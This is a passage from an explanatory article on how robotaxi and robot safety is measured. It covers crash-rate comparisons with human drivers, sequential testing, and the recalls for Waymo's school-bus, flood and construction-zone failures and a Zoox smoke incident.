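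Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare sooner. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. An earlier study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. More recently, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is outside the company, estimated roughly 65% fewer crashes. All three comparisons favour Waymo, but they count different events, so results ranging from 65% to 92% could all be correct.

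Much of the dispute is about the human baseline:

- Robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers often never report to the police. Researchers can adjust for the missing reports, but the result then depends on the adjustment. Counting only crashes that open an airbag largely avoids the problem.
- Robotaxis mostly drive in cities with mild weather. National averages include rural roads and snow, so researchers need human crash rates from the same streets and, ideally, the same hours.
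- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Comparing robotaxis with them shows whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. Comparing robotaxis with a sober, attentive driver in a new car is a harder test.
- Waymo employees took part in two of the three comparisons. Outsiders can check the reported crashes but depend on the company for the mileage.

These disputes affect estimates of the size of Waymo's safety advantage, but there is strong evidence that it has one in the places where it operates. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a persistent rare failure. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 80 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 400. One of the 80 happens when a car runs over a fallen rider, the only one the fleet meets over that distance. The fleet would hit a fallen rider every time, while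 a human would do so one time in ten. Fixing this failure would only reduce the fleet's injury crashes from 80 to 79, even though it makes the fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers to fallen riders. Some failures do not appear in crash counts at all, because the car blocks a road or breaks a traffic law without hitting anyone.

### How many trials a robot needs

Robot developers can repeat a failure on purpose, so they can collect enough trials to tell whether a fix works, but they often run too few. If an old model folds 18 of 20 shirts and a new one folds 19, the difference could easily be chance.

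Suppose a customer requires a robot that succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the developer believes its robot reaches 95%. In 180 attempts, a 90% robot would fail about 18 times and a 95% robot about nine. If the customer accepts up to 11 failures, a 90% robot has just under a 5% chance of passing and a 95% robot about an 80% chance. Comparing two models takes more attempts because both success rates are uncertain. Telling 90% from 95% with the same reliability takes about 340 attempts with each model, compared with 120 per task in the AgiBot fleet study.

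Testers naturally want to stop early when the result seems clear. If they apply an ordinary test after every attempt and stop as soon as it favours the new model, they will approve useless changes well over 5% of the time, because each look is another chance for luck to decide. A sequential test sets its stopping rules in advance to allow for this. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are for a 95% robot and for a 90% robot:

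$$R=\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{\text{successes}}\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

Each success raises $R$ by about 5.6%, and each failure halves it. The testers accept the robot once $R$ reaches 16 and reject it once $R$ falls to 0.21, which keeps the error rates close to those of the fixed test. A robot passes if its first 52 attempts all succeed, and it fails if three of its first 12 attempts fail. On average, the test takes roughly 120 attempts if the robot's true success rate is 95% and 75 if it is 90%, compared with 180 for the fixed test.

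In 2025, researchers at Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute published a sequential test called STEP for comparing two robot models. It lets testers check the results as they come in and stop early when one model is clearly better, without raising the risk of a false conclusion. When the models perform similarly, the test requires more attempts, up to a limit set beforehand.

The attempts have to resemble the robot's real work, with objects placed at random and the two models alternated so that a worn gripper or a change in the light affects both equally. Rare failures still need far more attempts than either kind of test provides. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 1,000 folds takes about 3,000 folds without that failure. At two minutes per shirt, that would take one robot 100 hours and a fleet of 96 about one hour.

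## How fixes for four rare failures fared on public roads

Robotaxi companies learn whether a fix works mostly by sending cars back into traffic, whereas a robotics company can test a fix by having a robot fold 3,000 shirts. Federal recall filings let outsiders follow four robotaxi failures from the first incident to the months after the fix. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway construction zones. A car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into smoke from a fire.

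### The school bus recall

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car breaking this rule. NHTSA found that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

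Waymo explained the failure in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software inferred that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

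Waymo's monitoring recorded the first such event on September 22. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall in December. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

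The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had documented 19 illegal passes by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations to Waymo. Five of them came after Waymo told the district on November 5 that updates were in place, School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved in those five passes may not have received the update yet. In early December, the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars around them in a parking lot for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation. By mid-January, the count of illegal passes had reached 24.

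In one of the incidents, on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was approaching a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says the car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a driver behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

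On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) says the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

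### Which step failed

Waymo's diagnosis was probably incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six passes in Atlanta since May, which suggests that at least one happened before the August release. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that some cars in Austin had not stopped at all before approaching a bus, but the defect described in the filing affects cars that have stopped or are stopping. If some passes had other causes, reordering two priorities would not have prevented them. The November update also changed other behavior around school buses, but Waymo has not said how.

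If the stated cause is right, more clips of school buses would not have helped much, because the car had already recognised the bus and responded to it. The December session in the parking lot could show whether the software detected the lights and stop arms of seven different buses, but it could not reproduce a busy street where the software has to predict whether a bus is waiting for the car to move. Waymo has not said whether it retrained a model or changed a hand-written rule, so outsiders cannot judge the training.

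Testing failed at least once, when Waymo installed the August release across the fleet without catching that it made the cars worse at something they had mostly handled. Replaying old scenes would have revealed this only if they included a car waiting at a bus where the software might classify the car as blocking the bus. The filing with NHTSA reports that the November update passed validation, but not how many buses the tests involved or whether any were on public roads.

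The January 12 pass was partly a failure of human help. The car had stopped and would presumably have stayed stopped until the remote assistant answered. Perception may also have contributed, since the software needed human help to determine whether the signals were active. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and nobody has published how many of the other late incidents involved a remote assistant.

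The number of incidents is also unclear. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the two school districts had counted 25 passes by late November. If most incidents came after the update, more than 12 should have followed it by Waymo's count, or more than 25 by the districts' count. Austin's published total rose by only five between late November and mid-January, so the rest must have happened later or elsewhere, unless NHTSA counts incidents differently.

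Waymo's record since March is encouraging because all of Austin's buses have cameras, so a pass there would be hard to miss. But schools were closed for part of that time, and Waymo has not said how many stopped buses its cars encountered. The public record also doesn't show which software version was running in each incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether the November update failed or a later one succeeded.

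### Whether a stopped school bus is rare

Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". But stopped school buses are common. Austin's school district has 519 buses, and if each makes 20 stops a day, they stop more than 10,000 times every school day.

Human drivers often break the rule too. Hafezizadeh puts illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year. By mid-January, about halfway through the school year, Waymo's 24 would have been around 0.7% of the total. That share is hard to interpret because Waymo has not published how often its cars met a stopped bus. If they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that did, they passed illegally about seven times as often as the average driver, but if they made up 2%, they did so about a third as often. Peña's comparison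 with human drivers depends on this missing figure.

The unusual part may have been the combination of a stopped bus and a prediction that the car was in its way. A search of the logs for rare objects would have missed this combination, as it would have missed Koopman's pedestrian at the stop sign.

Stopped buses are so common, though, that Waymo could test this correction on the road in a way it could not for fallen riders. If its Austin cars met 100 stopped buses a day, they would meet 3,000 in 30 school days. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

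### Floods, construction zones and smoke

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek. As with the school buses, the software detected the hazard but chose the wrong action.

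Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. On May 11, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo that the company still had to file a description of the final remedy. Nine days later, the restrictions failed in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that a car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued a warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) describes how a reporter filmed her ride in another Waymo car as it repeatedly entered flooded streets.

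By November, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were stopping in flooded streets and blocking intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This is much safer than driving into a creek, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 and again on November 23, before the next storms arrived.

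The construction case began in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

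Waymo stopped freeway trips again and installed new software on all its driverless cars between June 16 and 29. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25. On November 5, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

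The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The incursions in April, May and November make that hard to accept. The DMV pointed out that the latest incursions came after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

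On June 20, an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by smoke and that nobody had yet marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company says it found no other event of this kind in its records. It tightened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released software on July 15 to detect heavy smoke. Because only one such failure was known before the fix, a few months without another would be little evidence that the software works.

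| Case | Stated cause | First remedy | Final remedy | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (Waymo, 3,067 cars) | The car moved to avoid blocking a bus | Software update | The same update | Federal inquiry into whether it worked |
| Floods (Waymo, 3,791 cars) | The car slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits based on weather and maps | Software, still in development in May | Bay Area service paused for storms |
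| Construction zones (Waymo, 3,871 cars) | Zone not recognised, or other hazards given priority | No freeway driving | Software and more remote assistance | Barred from California freeways; freeway rides suspended elsewhere |
| Smoke (Zoox, 105 cars) | Heavy smoke not detected | Keeping away from active fires | Software | Update released in July |

### Keeping cars away from the danger

Waymo first responded to the flood and construction cases by restricting where or when its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the freeway restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed new software.

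Limits can take effect faster than software fixes. Waymo's flood limits took effect on the day of the San Antonio incident, while its construction software took six weeks to reach the whole fleet after the Bay Area incidents. Limits also work when engineers don't yet understand the failure. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whether its software misreads cones or ranks hazards badly. Waymo defends its storm pauses on these grounds in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), arguing that a responsible operator knows when to keep its cars off the road.

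Passengers bear much of the burden when service is restricted. In May, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities because of flooding. Without freeways, trips may take longer and cost more than with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Limiting service by weather also depends on forecasts. Suppose a city has 40 days of forecast heavy rain a year, and its streets flood on four of them. Pausing on all 40 would close the service needlessly on 36, and a sudden storm like Atlanta's could still arrive while the cars are on the road.

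Limits can also slow learning, because cars that avoid floods collect no data on them. Waymo can partly make up for this by sending out test cars with trained staff behind the wheel, as it is doing on freeways. A lack of incidents during a pause doesn't show that the software has improved.

A limit on operating hours was well suited to school buses because they run at known times. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. The district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

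The limit would have been expensive because those hours cover a third of the day, including both rush hours. It could also have moved passengers into cars driven by humans, who made nearly all of Austin's illegal passes. However, it would have prevented the January 12 incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. Waymo could perhaps have gotten much of the benefit at lower cost by routing its cars away from bus stops at pick-up times.

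### Asking a person

Remote assistance can help a car in a situation its training never covered. At the fire scene, a remote worker helped the Zoox car back out. According to Zoox's filing, the worker guided the car, but Quartz (2026) describes the worker as taking remote control. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter freeway construction zones.

Help is only useful if the software requests it in time. The San Antonio car detected dangerous water and drove on, and Waymo's account of the incident mentions no request for help. A single event can also leave many cars needing help at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's cars standing in the middle of streets.

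Assistants also make mistakes, and even a low error rate adds up across a fleet. Suppose cars ask assistants about 200 school buses a day, half of them with active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 1% of those. One car a day would then drive past a stopped bus. If two assistants had to agree on "No", this would happen about once in 100 days if their mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both assistants would see the same images.

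A wrong "Yes" delays the car for a minute or so, but a wrong "No" can send it past children crossing the road. So it would make sense for a car to keep waiting at a possible school bus until it has stronger evidence than one assistant's answer.

### New cities and roads

Waymo's cars have run into new kinds of failure as the company has expanded. They started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. At the time, Mawakana said that freeways had different edge cases, and Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, said that construction and police activity could differ there too, according to Baron. Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones, and a year after the launch, one tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo had anticipated both kinds of situation but had not prepared its cars well enough for them.

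Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, including southern cities where a sudden downpour can flood low-lying roads within an hour or two. The Los Angeles Times reports that it launched in Denver in September but is still testing its cars in snow. Some experts worry that such failures will become more pronounced as robotaxis spread, according to Engadget. Failure rates measured in the old cities may therefore understate those in the new ones.

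Robotaxi companies reply that a lesson from one car reaches the whole fleet, whereas human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and Zoox released its smoke update to its whole fleet less than four weeks after the incident. No campaign to retrain human drivers could work that quickly, but they can improve too. Austin had 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before the district put cameras on its buses. The number has since dropped to just over 7,000, which Hafezizadeh attributes partly to fewer repeat offenders.

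Shared software also spreads mistakes. The August 2025 release put the school bus defect in every car that received it. Cars with the same software can fail together, as five did in Phoenix on April 19 and seven in the Bay Area on May 18. By the end of June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars using what it learned from those incidents, but in November three of them drove into the same closure.
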